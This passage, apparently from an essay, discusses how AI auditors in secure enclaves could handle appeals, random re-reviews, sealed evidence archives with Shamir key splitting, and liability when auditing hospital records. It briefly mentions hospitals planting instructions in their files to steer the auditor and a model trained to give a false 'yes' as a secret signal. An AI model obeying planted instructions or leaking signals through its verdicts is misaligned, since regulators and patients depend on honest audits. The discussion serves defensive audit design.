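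- a second question whose answer explains the flag away, for example by showing that what looked like a public figure's name is the name of an internal product.

Suppose the model answered "yes" because it took a tenofovir prescription as a sign of HIV. The hospital sees the mistake in its log and knows the patient takes the drug for hepatitis B. It asks a fresh copy of the auditor whether the file contains a diagnosis of hepatitis B and a negative HIV test. Both sides have signed the prompts that govern appeals, which prevents the hospital from using the appeal to smuggle data out or the regulator from asking about something else.

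A dishonest hospital could keep trying corrections until one worked, much as a company could rerun an audit until it passed. Rinberg therefore adds a public ledger that nobody can edit. It records each appeal and each rejection, and a model in the enclave writes a few words about each successful appeal, such as "Corrected a misspelled name". A string of failures would point to cheating, because an honest hospital would make only an occasional correction and have it accepted at the first attempt.

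If the model is open, the hospital can rehearse its appeals in private, and the ledger won't record those attempts. It can rehearse planted text the same way, and choosing the model late would make both harder. The written summaries could also leak private data, since a public note about a corrected diagnosis could expose a patient. A fixed list of reasons, such as "typing error" and "mistaken identity", would be safer.

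Rinberg thinks this process can resolve practically any dispute, which seems too optimistic. It works for factual mistakes like the one about tenofovir. It would not settle whether "repeated chest infections" is a symptom or a hint of HIV, because the two sides already have the same facts and disagree about what they mean. The minimal correction is also risky, because the hospital could remove the flag by deleting evidence of a real violation, just as it could by fixing a typing error. Someone has to judge whether the hospital corrected the record or falsified it, and a laboratory report from outside the hospital would be better evidence than the hospital's own edit.

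An appeal also can't take back information. If someone had trained the model to give a false "yes" as a secret signal, the hospital might prove on appeal that the answer was wrong, but the regulator would already have received the signal.

### Nobody appeals against a wrong "no"

Rinberg's process corrects only errors that go against the hospital. If the model wrongly clears the hospital, the hospital has no reason to complain, the regulator doesn't know there is anything to appeal, and a patient who waited six hours doesn't know why.

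His design offers a partial remedy. He argues that because innocent parties can appeal, the two sides can accept a more suspicious model. It will miss fewer violations and raise more false alarms, but the parties it wrongly flags have both the motive and the evidence to correct those. More innocent hospitals would then have to go through appeals. In the earlier example of 10,000 hospitals, a fairly accurate auditor already flagged 495 that had done nothing wrong, and a more suspicious one would flag even more.

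The regulator can also reopen some of the "no" verdicts at random. Suppose the auditor catches only 46.7 per cent of violations, leaving 53 guilty hospitals among the 9,458 it cleared. If human reviewers examine 300 of the cleared hospitals, they have about an 81 per cent chance of finding at least one guilty hospital, but on average they will find fewer than two. These reviews would catch few offenders, but they would warn the regulator that the auditor is missing violations, which appeals from flagged hospitals cannot reveal.

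Patients could also have the right to trigger a review. A patient who suspects discrimination could ask to have the part of the audit that covered her file repeated, and the enclave could release the answer only to her. She could then appeal the verdict on the hospital with evidence that nobody else has a reason to bring.

### Keeping the evidence under lock

Repeating an audit or appealing its result requires evidence that deletion would destroy. That evidence can instead be kept encrypted so that only the agreed program can read it. In Rinberg's version, the enclave creates a pair of keys and publishes one, which anyone can use to encrypt data for the enclave. The hardware seals the other key to that program and chip, so after a restart, only the same program on the same chip can recover it.

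For an audit, the sealed archive might hold the log and the frozen copy of the files. The program could open the archive for an appeal, a repeat audit or a question from a court, and release only the result. This gives the regulator much more than a certificate alone, and it lets the hospital defend itself even if its own records have changed.

The archive also adds a risk of theft, even though it is a second, encrypted copy of patient records the hospital already holds. The log is more dangerous than its size suggests because it may collect in one place every phrase that led the model to think a patient had HIV. A thief could steal the archive and wait for someone to find a flaw in the enclave. A court or government might also order the parties to open the archive for a purpose nobody agreed to, such as investigating a patient.

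Archiving less would reduce these risks. The enclave could keep hashes of the replies instead of the replies, which it could rebuild from the hospital's frozen files when needed. Each SHA-256 hash takes 32 bytes, so a session with the maximum of 2,000 requests would need about 64 kilobytes. But the hospital could then make a repeat of the audit impossible by destroying its files, so the rules would have to treat destroying them as a failed audit.

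If the key is sealed to one program and one chip, the evidence is lost if the chip fails. If the developers fix a security flaw, the program's measurement changes and the new version can't recover the key. The parties would have to keep running the flawed version or agree in advance on how to transfer the key to its replacement.

Splitting the key among several parties avoids depending on a single chip. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to do this in 1979. If the key is 7, for example, it can be hidden in the line *y* = 7 + 3*x*. The hospital gets the point (1, 10), the regulator (2, 13) and a patients' ombudsman (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line and find the key, which is the value of *y* at *x* = 0. One point alone reveals nothing, because a line through it could have any value there. Real systems do the same with very large numbers and remainders.

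With this arrangement, the hospital can't block an appeal if the other two agree to hear it, and it can't destroy the evidence by losing its share. But the regulator and the ombudsman could also combine their shares to read the archive. The three should therefore send their shares only to an attested enclave running the agreed program, so that no person ever holds the whole key. Requiring all three shares would stop the other two from opening the archive without the hospital, but it would also give the hospital its veto back. Splitting the key also gives little protection from a court if two of the holders are in the same country, because the court could compel both.

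The parties could set an expiry date for the archive, such as the end of the appeal period, and then destroy the shares. A short period is enough for appeals against a "yes", because the hospital knows at once that it wants to complain. Evidence of a wrong "no" may take years to appear, so a regulator that worries most about missed violations would want to keep the archive much longer than the patients might like.

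### Who answers for a wrong verdict

A human auditor who makes a serious mistake can lose her licence or face a lawsuit, but deleting an AI auditor punishes nobody. Rowstron's protocol doesn't specify who is responsible for errors in the audit. By countersigning, the hospital acknowledges what it showed the auditor and what the auditor concluded, but doesn't agree that the conclusion is correct.

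The surviving evidence can at least help to separate the causes, and a contract could assign responsibility accordingly.

| What went wrong | What would reveal it | Who could reasonably answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital planted instructions in its files | The signed chain and the log | The hospital |
| The question was badly worded | The signed question | The regulator, or both sides if they signed a plan |
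| A different program produced the verdict | An exact repeat that doesn't match | Whoever ran the machine, or the chip's maker if its protection failed |
| The model misread honest records | An exact repeat that matches, followed by a human reading | Whoever chose the model and acted on its verdict |

The last case is the hardest, because everyone may have followed the rules. If the regulator chose the model and fined the hospital based on one word, the regulator should bear the cost of the mistake. That would give it a reason to test the model properly and have a person read the relevant part of the log before imposing a penalty. If both sides chose the model, they could share the cost, or pay in advance into a fund for hospitals that win their appeals. These arrangements don't help the patients of a hospital that the model wrongly cleared, unless the contract also gives those patients a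 claim.
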